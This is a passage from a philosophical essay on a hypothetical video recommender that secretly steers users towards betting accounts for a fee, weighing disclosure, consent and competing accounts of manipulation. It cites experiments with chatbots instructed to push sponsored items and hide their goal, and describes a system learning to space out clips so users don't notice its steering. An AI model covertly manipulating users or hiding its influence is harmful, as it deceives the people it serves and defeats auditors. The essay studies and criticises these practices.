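The three statements are true, and each fully answers its own question. But they are the same for every user, while the recommender steers the football fan towards the bookmaker and a woman who is behind with her rent towards a loan. Neither of them could work this out from the statements, and even a list of the partners wouldn't tell them which one their own feed was promoting. Only the missing fourth answer would state the recommender's purpose.

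Publishing a recommender's ranking formula can also leave its purpose unstated. *Probing the Ethical Boundaries of Personalization* (Feng, Ibrahim and Yoo, 2024) lists the weights that Twitter released in 2023, none of which is for an action outside the app. The betting app's staff could use A/B tests to find the weights that bring in the most betting accounts, then publish a similar list with every number correct.

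### Agreeing to "as you see fit"

The man who ticked "optimise my feed as you see fit" agreed without knowing the purpose, but that alone doesn't make his consent invalid. Millum and Bromwich (2021) point out in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* that someone can lend a car for an hour without knowing why the borrower needs it.

They also compare two drug trials. In both, a researcher tells a volunteer that the drug has two particular risks and may have others that nobody knows about. In one trial, that is all she knows, but in the other she knows of a third risk and keeps quiet about it. The two volunteers have the same information, but only the first has given valid consent, because the second researcher has controlled the volunteer's decision by withholding information. On this account, people who ask for consent must disclose what they know if they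 have reason to think it relevant and judge that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it.

The operator knows about the bookmaker's fee, which is plainly relevant to someone deciding whether to tick the box. It could argue that nobody expects operators to explain their feeds. This is a weak point in the account, because the less operators disclose, the less users will expect them to disclose. But if the app labels its ordinary adverts, users can reasonably assume that nobody is paying the operator to promote the unlabelled videos.

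Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, discusses someone who agrees to a surprise. If the surprise is a punch, they can fairly complain that they didn't agree to that, because they had other kinds of surprise in mind. The man who ticked the box probably had in mind a feed that suited him better, perhaps with a few more adverts, rather than a month of videos chosen to get him to bet.

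Dougherty holds that failing to disclose something invalidates consent only if that failure explains why the person agreed. A keen gambler who would have ticked the box anyway may therefore have given valid consent, although the operator still wronged him by taking the risk that the information mattered. The football fan, who would have refused if told, did not give valid consent. The operator can't tell the two apart without asking them.

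Medical research does use a fairly open-ended form of consent, in which people donate blood or tissue to a biobank for studies that nobody has designed yet. In *Why would notice and consent not be adequate?*, a discussion thread on web standards, darobin notes that this "broad consent" is usually limited in scope, if not in detail, and that ethics boards still oversee the research. Consent to "as you see fit" has neither the limit nor the oversight.

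A closer comparison may be a patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best. She leaves the means to him because they both want her to recover. The man who ticks the box also leaves the means to the operator, but he thinks their shared aim is a feed he will enjoy.

### Whether the operator could defend it openly

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein adopt a test from the philosopher John Rawls, which they call the publicity principle. Under this principle, a government shouldn't choose a policy it couldn't or wouldn't defend publicly to its citizens. They think it is a good guide for companies too. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level passes easily, because the manager could put up a sign explaining the layout and few diners would mind.

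The language app also passes, since it tells the woman what it is doing. The betting feed's operator could defend the feed publicly, perhaps by arguing that adults are free to bet, but it fails the test if it is unwilling to give its users the same defence.

But the test is hypothetical, so an operator who sincerely thinks betting is harmless fun may decide that it could defend the feed, and then tell nobody. The philosopher Luc Bovens (2009) set a stricter requirement, that a watchful person should be able to spot each instance of the influence. Diners can see where the fruit is, but the football fan can't tell whether a tipster's clip is in his feed because of his tastes or because of the fee.

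Researchers can also apply the principle in an experiment by telling people a recommender's purpose and measuring how much of its influence remains, which is the part that didn't depend on secrecy.

### What happens when people know the purpose

*Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems* (Mondragón Briseño, 2024), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, seems to measure how stating a recommender's purpose changes its influence. It reports that a book recommender that secretly favoured thrillers shifted readers' preferences by 9.79%. The shift was 4.01% when readers knew it favoured thrillers, and 2.58% when it did not favour them.

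But these 150 readers were simulated, based on records from the book site Goodreads. Each version of the simulation covered 500 days and ran 20 times. A reader took the top book on a list about half the time, the second book a quarter of the time, and so on. "Preferences" meant the mix of genres a reader had read, and the percentage measures how far that mix moved from where it started.

In the 4.01% version, only half the readers knew about the priority, and the program stopped favouring thrillers in those readers' lists. The simulation therefore assumed that disclosure works. The figure is also oddly low, since the average would have been about 6.2% if half the readers had shifted by 9.79% and half by 2.58%. The result may have depended on which readers were informed, because those who read very few books shifted the most.

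Three experiments from 2026 tested disclosure on people using chatbots rather than feeds. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw the same notice and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

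*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the catalogue to be sponsored. Some groups used a chatbot that was instructed to push the sponsored books. One of these groups was warned about this and saw "Sponsored" labels.

In Smith, Eslami and colleagues' *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some also saw an interface that labelled the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies, highlighted the wording and explained what hidden incentive the tactics might serve.

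| Experiment | What people learned | Influence without disclosure | Influence with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | It is an AI | 12.6-point change in attitude | 13.1-point change |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | It is an AI, and what its instructions are | 12.6-point change in attitude | 6.3-point change |
| Salvi and colleagues | It promotes some books, and which ones | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% |
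| Smith and colleagues | Its tactics and hidden incentives | Change in belief towards its goal | 78% smaller change |

The AI notice made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group realised that they were talking to an AI. Telling people that their feed is personalised may be just as ineffective, since many of them know that too. Revealing the chatbot's instructions halved its effect. If stating the betting feed's purpose also halved its effect, the feed would produce 1,500 extra accounts instead of 3,000, and the operator would lose $150,000. People who saw the instructions also favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. Operators therefore have good reasons not to state the purpose of their feeds.

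The small fall in the book experiment was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a fall of about 12 percentage points. The warning left most of the chatbot's influence in place. If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book, so the chatbot's pushing added about 41 points without the warning and 35 with it.

Disclosure may work best when it gives people a reason to resist. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others, and a reader who liked the sound of one had little reason to avoid it. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking $1 fell by only about five percentage points, from roughly a third. Disclosing a chatbot's harmful goal would give users more reason to resist. Learning about the bookmaker would probably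 deter the football fan, who could lose money, more than it would deter a keen gambler.

All these effects come from a single session, but a feed would show its notice day after day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such disclosures.

### What a usable statement would contain

The operator could state the betting feed's purpose in one sentence: "We choose some of your videos to get you to open an account with a betting company, which pays us $100 if you do." The switch could appear next to this statement. Users could tap to see which signals the system uses and whether it also controls the timing and length of videos. They could also see the results of the operator's A/B test, in which eight in 1,000 people opened an account with the steering on and five in 1,000 with it off.

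Smith and colleagues found support for this layered design when they interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of their interface. Participants rarely used a side panel listing every tactic the system had detected, and many found it overwhelming. They paid more attention to short tags under the chatbot's messages. One said they had already felt the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

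The wording also has to be specific. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a study in which people found the word "analytics" misleading when an organisation gave it, without further context, as the reason for collecting data. "Partner recommendations" is similarly misleading without an explanation.

The proposals in *Better Feeds* would make a false or partial statement of purpose harder to maintain. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish the data and weights behind a feed, along with the metrics they use to judge their product teams. This could expose an operator that publishes a formula based on likes and replies but rewards its staff for new betting accounts. Platforms would also have to publish the overall results of their year-long holdout tests and let independent auditors check them.

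The report proposes that platforms offer users an easy choice of recommenders, at least one of them optimised for long-term value to the user. Platforms would also have to respect requests to see or block particular kinds of item, so someone who blocked gambling would see no tipsters. Children would by default get a recommender designed for their long-term benefit, or one without personalisation if the platform didn't know enough to build the first kind.

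Moehring and colleagues are mainly concerned with feeds that maximise engagement, and their core list of disclosures has no separate entry for a target behaviour. If it had one, the operator of the betting feed could not complete the list without stating which behaviour the feed is designed to encourage.

Auditors would need to check the controls as well. Feng and colleagues cite research in which people were more satisfied when they had controls, even if the controls changed nothing. They also note that users often don't know such settings exist.

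### Learned goals, unread notices and the burden on users

An operator can state the purpose of a recommender even if the system learned what to do by trial and error, because people at the company set the reward. A reward such as "$100 for each new account" is easy to put into words. The company may well be unable to explain why the feed shows the comedian before the tipster, but users can know what the feed is for without a description of every tactic it has learned.

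The objection is stronger when the outcome is unexpected, as when a feed rewarded only for clicks makes its users more extreme. Dougherty imagines two researchers, one in 1900 and one in 2000, who each give a patient a radium enema without mentioning the danger of radiation. Only the researcher in 2000 has a duty to mention it, because in 1900 nobody has discovered the danger yet.

An operator that has never tested for side effects is somewhere between the two. On Millum and Bromwich's account, it can't control people's decisions by withholding what it doesn't know, even if it was negligent not to find out. Dougherty's duty extends to what the operator could reasonably be expected to know. Dougherty's seems the better standard for feeds, because A/B tests are routine and an operator shouldn't benefit from choosing not to run one.

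A second objection is that nobody reads notices. Skipping a notice, like skipping terms of service, doesn't by itself make someone's consent invalid. Dougherty applies this only to terms of reasonable length, so it wouldn't excuse an operator that mentioned the bookmaker on page 30. People do notice short, prominent messages, and 97.8% of those who saw only the AI notice remembered it afterwards. But they don't always use what they have seen. In the book experiment, people who had seen the warning and labels scored only 35% on average when the researchers asked whether the chatbot had favoured any books, and which ones.

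Even if users ignore a notice stating a recommender's purpose, journalists and auditors can compare it with what the feed does. This is useful only if the operator has to tell the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that statements of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

The objection that disclosure shifts the burden to users is harder to answer. Someone who reads the notice still has to resist each clip. Smith and colleagues point out that knowing a system is manipulating you doesn't tell you how to respond. A user who sees plainly labelled betting adverts can only scroll past them or leave the app.

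Leaving the steering off by default would move much of that burden back to the operator. A user who never read the notice would get the ordinary feed, and the operator would have to persuade people to accept being steered towards becoming a bookmaker's customers.

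## When influence by a feed is manipulation

Feeds influence people in acceptable ways as well as manipulative ones, and philosophers disagree about what separates the two. Many people would call the betting feed manipulative. On some accounts it clearly is, but on another the answer depends on what its operator believes.

### Six kinds of influence

The table shows how a video app could use each kind of influence to get a man to open a betting account.

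| Kind | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives him reasons he can weigh | A video that accurately compares the bookmaker's odds with its rivals' |
| Incentive | Openly makes one option more attractive | A $10 bonus for opening an account |
| Nudge | Rearranges the options without removing any or changing what they cost | The bookmaker's video, plainly labelled, at the top of the feed |
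| Coercion | Leaves him no acceptable alternative | The app locks ten years of family photos until he opens an account |
| Deception | Gives him a false belief | A clip stating that most customers make a profit |
| Manipulation | Steers his decision without giving him reasons or forcing him | The feed detects that he is lonely late at night and shows him clips of friends betting together |

The lonely man may not know why he acted, unlike a man who opens an account to get his photos back. But the categories overlap, and many philosophers treat deception as a form of manipulation.

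Nudges are hard to classify because every feed has to put something first. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, found 87 nudging techniques in the research literature and point out that ranking items, or leaving some out, is itself a nudge. Under Thaler and Sunstein's original definition, a nudge must aim to help the person it influences. Ranking a bookmaker first for a fee uses the same technique but doesn't meet that definition.

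The need to put something first in a feed doesn't excuse whatever the operator chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, compares this to a crowded underground train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to shove someone out of the doors because they are competing for the same job.

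### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. One such weakness is the tendency to think something is common because examples come easily to mind. Exploiting weaknesses is the usual method, but secrecy is the only part they consider strictly necessary. Their test is therefore:

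*Does someone intentionally influence a person's decision in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover?*

Secrecy matters because people who know that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account. Suppose a man is trying not to drink, and his friends tempt him with martinis. They are doing it openly, so the decision is still his. But if other friends secretly arrange for him to see articles about the calories in alcohol, they manipulate him, even if he is later glad he didn't drink. By the same reasoning, a language app that secretly steered people towards paid lessons would be manipulative even if the lessons were good.

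The betting feed meets the test because its operator hides from the football fan why it shows him these clips. Susser and colleagues say someone has been manipulated only if the influence affected their decision. We can therefore call the operator's practice manipulative without knowing which account holders it manipulated.

Ordinary personalisation usually doesn't meet the test, because people expect a feed to show them what it predicts they will like. Autoplay probably doesn't either. Uber's app similarly offers drivers their next trip before the current one ends, which takes advantage of people's need for time to decide. Susser and colleagues don't consider this clearly manipulative, because drivers can see what is happening.

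### Does this test condemn too much?

Nobody is aware of everything that affects their decisions. Shoppers may not notice the music in a shop, and few users of X could say how much weight it gives a like. If every unnoticed influence were manipulation, no feed could avoid manipulating its users. Sunstein asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets would also have to explain the psychology of fear.

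Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on assumptions that are usually right. Smokers can guess why the pictures are there. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce them, hoping that people would drink instead of smoke, smokers would have good reason to feel manipulated. On this view, an influence is hidden in the relevant sense if it defeats assumptions that people normally rely on, and influences that nobody intended don't count.

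This reply works fairly well for feeds. X's users don't know the feed's weights, but they can assume that it favours posts that similar users react to. The bookmaker's fee is more like the alcohol industry's bribe. But the reply has the same weakness as Millum and Bromwich's account of disclosure, because the betting feed would count as less manipulative if people came to expect secret promotion.

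Other critics argue that the test is too narrow, since nagging and guilt-tripping seem manipulative even though everyone can see them happening. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives the example of a woman who works in online marketing and hasn't planned to have children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why, but she still begins to doubt her choice. Defenders of the hidden-influence account would say that the adverts gave her bad reasons but didn't manipulate her.

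Klenk also objects that, on this account, influence stops being manipulation if the victim notices it. Governments might then decide to educate users instead of restraining operators. But Susser and colleagues can still condemn the operator's practice, which is the same whether or not one football fan notices it.

### Causing a mistake

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's "psychological levers". There are three levers, each with an ideal setting:

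- *Belief*: people should believe what is true and attend to what is relevant. A month of clips about real winners could contain nothing false and still keep the losers out of mind.
- *Desire*: people should most want what they think they have most reason to do. The feed might tempt a man who has decided not to gamble.
- *Emotion*: a feeling should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters. Excitement before kick-off could make the risk of losing seem unimportant.

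The test is:

*Does the influencer intend to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the influencer thinks is ideal for that person?*

Noggle models manipulation on lying, which depends on what the speaker believes. A man who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong, but he isn't lying. Similarly, an advertiser who sincerely believes what an advert conveys isn't manipulating anyone, though other criticisms may apply.

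*The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) discusses a later version of the theory, which Noggle defended in a 2025 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this version also covers pressure such as nagging, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgement. Critics may not accept that explanation of pressure. If it is right, a feed manipulates a woman when its operator deliberately uses cliffhangers to keep her watching after she has decided to go to bed, even if she recognises the trick.

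By this test, the operator of the betting feed manipulates people if it knows that the clips make winning look easier than it is and uses them for that reason. It isn't manipulating anyone if it believes the clips give a fair picture of betting. Ordinary personalisation isn't manipulation either, because showing a repair video to someone who enjoys repairs isn't an attempt to cause a mistake.

*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's theory as the most significant of those that focus on the influencer. The theory has an awkward consequence, which is that two operators could run identical feeds with identical results, and only the less sincere one would be manipulating people. Noggle admits that outsiders will find it hard to establish what an influencer thought someone ought to believe or feel.

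Other philosophers define a mistake by objective standards. By that definition, both operators manipulate people if the clips are misleading. This seems more practical for feeds, because an auditor can't read an operator's mind but could compare how often people win in the clips with how often real customers win.

### Not caring about reasons

Klenk thinks manipulation is careless influence, and his test has two parts:

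*Does someone aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a particular method? And do they choose that method without caring whether it shows the person any reasons there may be for doing so?*

One test for manipulation is whether the influencer would have used the method even if it gave people no reason to act. For example, the meditation app Headspace sends users notifications about being mindful. Its designers aren't manipulating anyone if they send these notifications to show users why meditating is worthwhile, but they are if they would have sent them anyway because they increase use of the app.

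The betting feed clearly meets this test. Its operator would show an accurate comparison of odds if that brought in the most accounts, but would replace it as soon as the tipster brought in more. The feed would still be manipulative even if betting suited the football fan and one of the clips happened to show him why.

Ordinary personalisation is harder to judge. For Klenk, a feed that picks videos people have good reason to watch is still manipulative if its operator doesn't care about showing them those reasons. Choosing preview pictures because they accurately show what is in a video would not be manipulative, but choosing whichever pictures get the most clicks would be, and many existing feeds are probably closer to the latter.

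Klenk accepts that a great many commercial dealings count as manipulation on his account, but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, since parents often have to influence small children without explaining themselves. This is consistent, but it makes "manipulation" less useful as a criticism. If the betting feed and an ordinary feed both manipulate people, something else has to explain why the betting feed seems worse.

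### Where the accounts disagree

| Case | Hidden influence | Intended mistake | Not caring about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting feed whose operator knows the clips mislead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same feed, but its operator sincerely thinks the clips are fair | Yes | No | Yes |
| Labelled betting adverts, chosen to make people forget the odds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Language app that sends whatever reminders get the user to practise, at her request | No | No | Yes |
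| Ordinary personalisation | No | No | Often |

The labelled adverts are a problem for the hidden-influence account, because an advert can exploit someone's excitement even when it is labelled. The language app is a problem for Klenk's account, since it seems odd to say that the app manipulates a woman by doing what she asked.

Disagreements like these have led some philosophers to give up on a strict definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argued in a 2025 book that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features it has. These include exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects, and departing from what people expect in the situation. The betting feed has most of these features, while a feed that ranks by taste may have few. Cohen's view fits these cases well, but it doesn't give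 designers an exact limit, and a law would need a more precise test.

### Measuring manipulation by a recommender

Philosophers developed these tests mainly for manipulation by people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses systems that might manipulate people without their designers intending it, and describes four dimensions that a definition could use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An auditor with full access to the betting feed could try to measure each.

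A system has an incentive to change people if doing so raises its reward, as with user tampering. This incentive is obvious from the betting feed's reward. To check for it in a feed rewarded for viewing time, the auditor would have to examine the whole training process, including how staff choose between versions.

A system may not act on an incentive, so Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to describe behaviour that can be understood as planning towards an objective. The term does not imply that the system has a mind. The researchers discuss a proposal to test for intent by changing the consequences of a system's actions and seeing whether its behaviour adapts.

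For example, an auditor could train two copies of the betting feed on simulated users. In one simulation, tipster clips would lead users to open accounts, and in the other, comedy sketches would. If each copy learned to show the kind of clip that led to accounts in its own simulation, this would be good evidence that it selected those clips to get users to open accounts. If both copies showed the same mix, the feed might include tipster clips simply because they were popular.

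Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system steers them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask them, but they may misunderstand the system, and a question like "Is this feed trying to get you to bet?" encourages them to say yes. An auditor could instead show users pairs of clips from their own feeds, one chosen to suit their tastes and the other because it earns a fee from a bookmaker, and ask which is which. If they were right only half the time, the steering would be well hidden.

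To measure harm, an auditor could ask whether people would have been better off without the steering. Suppose an A/B test has a million users in each group, and new account holders lose an average of $300 in their first year. If 8,000 people open accounts with steering and 5,000 do without it, the groups lose $2.4 million and $1.5 million respectively, so the steering has cost users $900,000.

That figure doesn't measure how much harm the feed has done. Some people may think the fun was worth $300, and a few may have lost far more than they could afford. Assessing the harm requires deciding what counts as being better off, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is contentious. They suggest asking people about their meta-preferences beforehand and, afterwards, whether they approve of the changes, though steering could shape the later answer.

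Leaving a dimension out of the definition changes which systems count as manipulative. A definition that ignores intent may include a feed that shows someone a harmful clip once, at random, to learn how people react. One that counts all deliberate influence, harmful or not, includes a system that chooses maths exercises to help students learn.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This seems too simple. The woman who sees the baby adverts hasn't agreed to their influence, but nobody is forcing her to do anything.

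### Whose intention?

The hidden-influence, mistake and carelessness accounts all require a manipulator who has an aim. A ranking model has no thoughts about the football fan, so it may seem unable to manipulate him.

One reply is that the intention belongs to the operator. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describe the traditional view that computers inherit their intentions from the people who make and run them. The operator of the betting feed didn't choose the tipster, but it set the reward and decided not to tell users. The operator is like a shop owner who pays staff by the sale and deliberately doesn't ask how they make sales. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, holds that a manipulator only has to intend a result and be reckless about how to get it.

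This reply works well for the hypothetical recommender, whose operator has by definition chosen a target behaviour. It fits Klenk's test especially closely, but Noggle's less well, because an operator that leaves everything to training may have no opinion about any particular clip. But its staff can check which clips the feed has learned to use. If they discover that it works by hiding losses and leave it running, it is much harder to believe that they don't intend the mistake.

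The operator's intentions help less when nobody at the company wanted the user tampering. A second reply is to look at the system's functional goals, the results it reliably adjusts its behaviour to achieve. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that people can treat modern systems as agents that have goals and a model of their surroundings. In this sense, a feed could aim to hide its influence. If users who notice the steering leave, the system may learn to space out the betting clips so that fewer people notice. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for such systems.

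Some accounts of manipulation require more than functional goals. A model that predicts clicks has no view of what its users ought to feel, so it can't intend to cause a mistake in Noggle's original sense. In 2021, Klenk raised the opposite problem. If machines can't understand reasons, they can't aim to reveal them, so all their influence may be manipulative. Language models can now set out reasons at length, but a ranking model trained to predict likes and viewing time still isn't trained to give reasons.

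A third reply is to stop looking for an intention. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that it is often more useful to identify what people object to in an influence and ask whether that is a problem. An auditor could report that a feed hides its purpose, targets lonely people and costs them money, without deciding whether it manipulates them. Such a report would also cover unintended harm, which can be just as bad for the user. But to decide how much to blame the operator, we would still need to know whether it wanted the result or merely failed to check for it.

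## Whether the hypothetical recommender differs morally from ordinary personalisation

Many people would think the betting feed worse than a feed that ranks videos by taste, whatever they mean by manipulation. Researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so it would be useful to have an argument that doesn't depend on the word. Here is one:

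1. Ordinary personalisation serves an aim the user already has, such as finding good football clips.
2. The hypothetical recommender puts the operator's aim in its place.
3. The user hasn't agreed to this.
4. The operator hasn't told the user, who therefore can't correct for it or refuse.
5. Using someone in this way is wrong even if no harm follows.

If all five premises are true, the hypothetical recommender wrongs its users in a way that ordinary personalisation doesn't.

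### Changing one condition at a time

The language app differs from the betting feed in too many ways for a fair test. A better test keeps the bookmaker, the fee and the clips the same and changes only what the football fan knows and has agreed to.

| Version of the feed | Stated purpose | Consent | His remaining complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The betting feed | No | No | The operator steers him without his knowledge |
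| The same clips, labelled, with a plain notice | Yes | No | He has to resist the clips or leave the app |
| The same clips, after he ticks "as you see fit" | No | In general terms | The operator kept back the fact most likely to change his mind |
| The same clips, after he reads the notice and turns the steering on | Yes | Yes | Perhaps that betting is bad for him |

The notice alone makes a large difference, because he can now discount what the tipster tells him. He still hasn't consented, but advertisers don't ask for consent before putting up billboards either. The lack of consent matters more when the influence is hard to avoid, as when an operator uses someone's viewing history to choose hundreds of videos for them.

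Ticking a consent box makes much less difference. The philosopher Kleingeld explains why in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, which interprets Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never use people merely as means to our ends. She argues that the person has to consent to being used in a particular way for a particular end, so they need to know what that end is. An operator therefore has to state its purpose to get this kind of consent, though stating it isn't enough.

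Kleingeld adds that we must, as a matter of principle, make our use of someone depend on their consent. She imagines a dictator who forces members of a persecuted group into dangerous medical experiments. One victim agrees because he thinks the research will help humanity, but the dictator would have used him anyway. It would be odd to say that she uses every victim except him merely as a means. By this standard, the betting feed also wrongs the keen gambler who would have welcomed it, because the operator would have steered him regardless of what he wanted.

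The missing consent and notice can't be the whole difference, though, since ordinary feeds often lack both. They matter because of premise 2. Silence is much easier to excuse when the two parties want the same thing. A waiter who brings the wine a customer ordered has nothing to explain. But if the customer asks for advice and the waiter recommends a bottle because the vineyard secretly pays him a commission, the customer has a complaint, even if the wine is good.

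### Using someone without harming them

Premise 5 needs care, because people use each other all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that waiters use customers to earn tips and customers use waiters to get dinner. Platforms with ordinary feeds also use their viewers to earn advertising revenue. The question is what makes some uses wrong.

One answer is that the football fan can skip any clip but can't refuse the steering, because he doesn't know about it. The same is true when a fridge repairer tricks a customer into paying for an expensive repair. The customer could turn down the repair, but he doesn't know there is a trick to refuse.

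Steering the football fan towards a bet can be wrong even if he loses nothing. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, give a similar example about the body. Suppose you could help other people by cutting off some of a sleeping person's hair, and the sleeper would never find out. The effect on the sleeper would be trivial, but doing it without their consent would still be wrong. Likewise, if the fan bets $5, wins and enjoys himself, he can still complain that the decision was his to make without interference.

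But secretly using someone isn't always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes young hikers who are lost on a mountain. They follow a man who seems to know the way down, keeping out of sight because they are embarrassed. They give him no chance to decide whether to help, yet it is hard to see what they have done wrong. One proposed explanation is that he has no right to that choice, but this doesn't tell us when people do have such a right.

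A simpler explanation is that the hikers don't change what the man does, since he would have taken the same path without them. They are like an operator that predicts who will open a betting account and doesn't interfere, whereas the betting feed changes what its users do. Lying to a relative to protect a surprise party does change what she does, but she would probably want the party to succeed. The premise is more plausible if we narrow it to the claim that it is wrong to secretly change what someone does for an end they don't share, unless there is a very good reason.

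The remaining 992,000 users never open an account. The encyclopedia discusses a salesman who tries to blackmail a colleague into giving him something she would have given him anyway. She thinks he is joking and hands it over. Some philosophers think he has wronged her, while others think he has only shown a bad attitude. The users who resisted the betting feed have a somewhat stronger complaint than she does, because the operator filled part of their feeds with videos chosen to benefit the bookmaker.

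### Is it only a matter of degree?

One objection is that premise 1 describes very few real feeds, because companies run nearly all of them for profit. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes recommenders generally as tools for influencing people towards a specific behavioural, economic or political outcome. If that is right, the betting feed differs from other feeds only in degree.

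Ordinary feeds also get users' preferences wrong, since viewing time doesn't show why someone stayed on a video. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown points out that a person may stop scrolling for twelve seconds only because their spouse is talking to them.

In *Free and Always Will Be?*, Norlock argues that ethicists have focused on obvious abuses, such as online harassment, and overlooked how everyday social media use undermines people's autonomy. One of her examples is the habit of never giving anything full attention, which platforms encourage with unpredictable rewards.

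A business can profit by serving people's aims, as a restaurant does when it cooks what they order, or a feed does when it earns more by finding better football clips. Misjudging what users want is also different from replacing their wishes, just as misdiagnosing a patient is different from prescribing a drug because its manufacturer pays the doctor.

A simple formula shows what is and isn't a matter of degree. Suppose a feed ranks videos by

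score = fit with the user's taste + *w* × expected fee

where *w* is the weight on the bookmaker's fee. For one man, a football clip scores 5 for taste and earns no fee. A tipster clip scores 3 for taste and 4 for the fee. With *w* at 0, the football clip wins by 5 to 3. The tipster overtakes it only when *w* rises above 0.5. With *w* at 0.4, the operator is already counting the fee, but these two clips stay in the same order. In a feed with millions of videos, though, many will be nearly tied, so even a small weight will change what somebody sees.

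Steering therefore comes in degrees, and so does the seriousness of the wrong. But whether the fee affects recommendations at all is a yes-or-no question, as is whether the operator has asked the user about it. A waiter on a small secret commission commits the same kind of wrong as one on a large secret commission, but a less serious one.

This answer applies to ordinary personalisation as defined here, but not to every feed that companies call personalised. If an operator knows that cliffhangers keep people watching after they want to stop, and uses them for that reason, it has replaced their aim with its own. Such a feed is morally closer to the betting feed than to one that ranks by taste. We can't tell how many existing feeds are like this without knowing what their operators test for and reward.

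### The comparison with advertising

Another objection is that advertisers have always tried to steer people towards profitable behaviour without their consent. Benn and Lazar accept much of this. They write that advertisers in general look for biases to exploit, so messages tailored to individuals are not very different. They regard most online targeting as a familiar way of dividing customers into groups.

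This defence works well for the labelled betting adverts but poorly for the betting feed, because people usually know when they are seeing an advert. The feed's closest older equivalent is a newspaper article that a company has secretly paid for, which is also objectionable.

Benn and Lazar suggest that persuasion can be wrong when the persuader conceals something that would make it less effective if known. For example, a company might advertise the same product to two people with conflicting messages, and each might resist if they saw the other's message. In the betting feed, the operator conceals the fee.

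Unlike a poster, the betting feed also adapts to each user, so the system learns from the football fan's own reactions how to steer him. An advertiser that kept notes on one man for a month and secretly rewrote his newspaper each morning would seem sinister, even if each article were harmless.

### A feed that secretly reduces gambling

Suppose instead that a health insurer pays the app $100 for every betting account the feed prevents, as estimated by an A/B test. The feed shows fewer tipsters and more clips about other ways to enjoy football, and the number of new betting accounts per million users falls from 5,000 to 2,000. If new account holders lose an average of $300 in their first year, users save $900,000. The operator earns $300,000 and tells nobody. This feed meets all five conditions for the hypothetical recommender, but many people would be glad it existed.

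There is a serious case for keeping the steering secret. Nobody loses the option of betting or has to admit to having a gambling problem, and the feed helps people who would never ask for help. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, Crutchfield (2021) defends the far more radical policy of secretly giving everyone a substance that makes them morally better. Crutchfield argues that this offers the best chance of preventing widespread suffering and best promotes liberty, autonomy and equality. Critics reply that Crutchfield overlooks reasons why an open programme would respect people's autonomy more.

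People also help each other secretly in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on paternalism gives the example of a husband who hides sleeping pills from his depressed wife. Few people would insist that he tell her where they are.

But the husband knows his wife, the danger may be immediate, and he can explain himself when she is better. The feed steers a million people indefinitely, and most of them were never going to bet. Its operator also has a financial interest in overestimating how much good it does.

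The main question is how much the secrecy achieves. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, telling people a chatbot's instructions halved its influence. If openness also halved this feed's effect, the feed would prevent 1,500 accounts instead of 3,000, and users would save $450,000 less. That loss would matter, but it would probably be smaller in practice, because people have less reason to resist a feed whose aim they share. Most participants in the digital addiction experiment set binding limits on their own phone use, which suggests that many people would turn on a setting that helped them gamble less.

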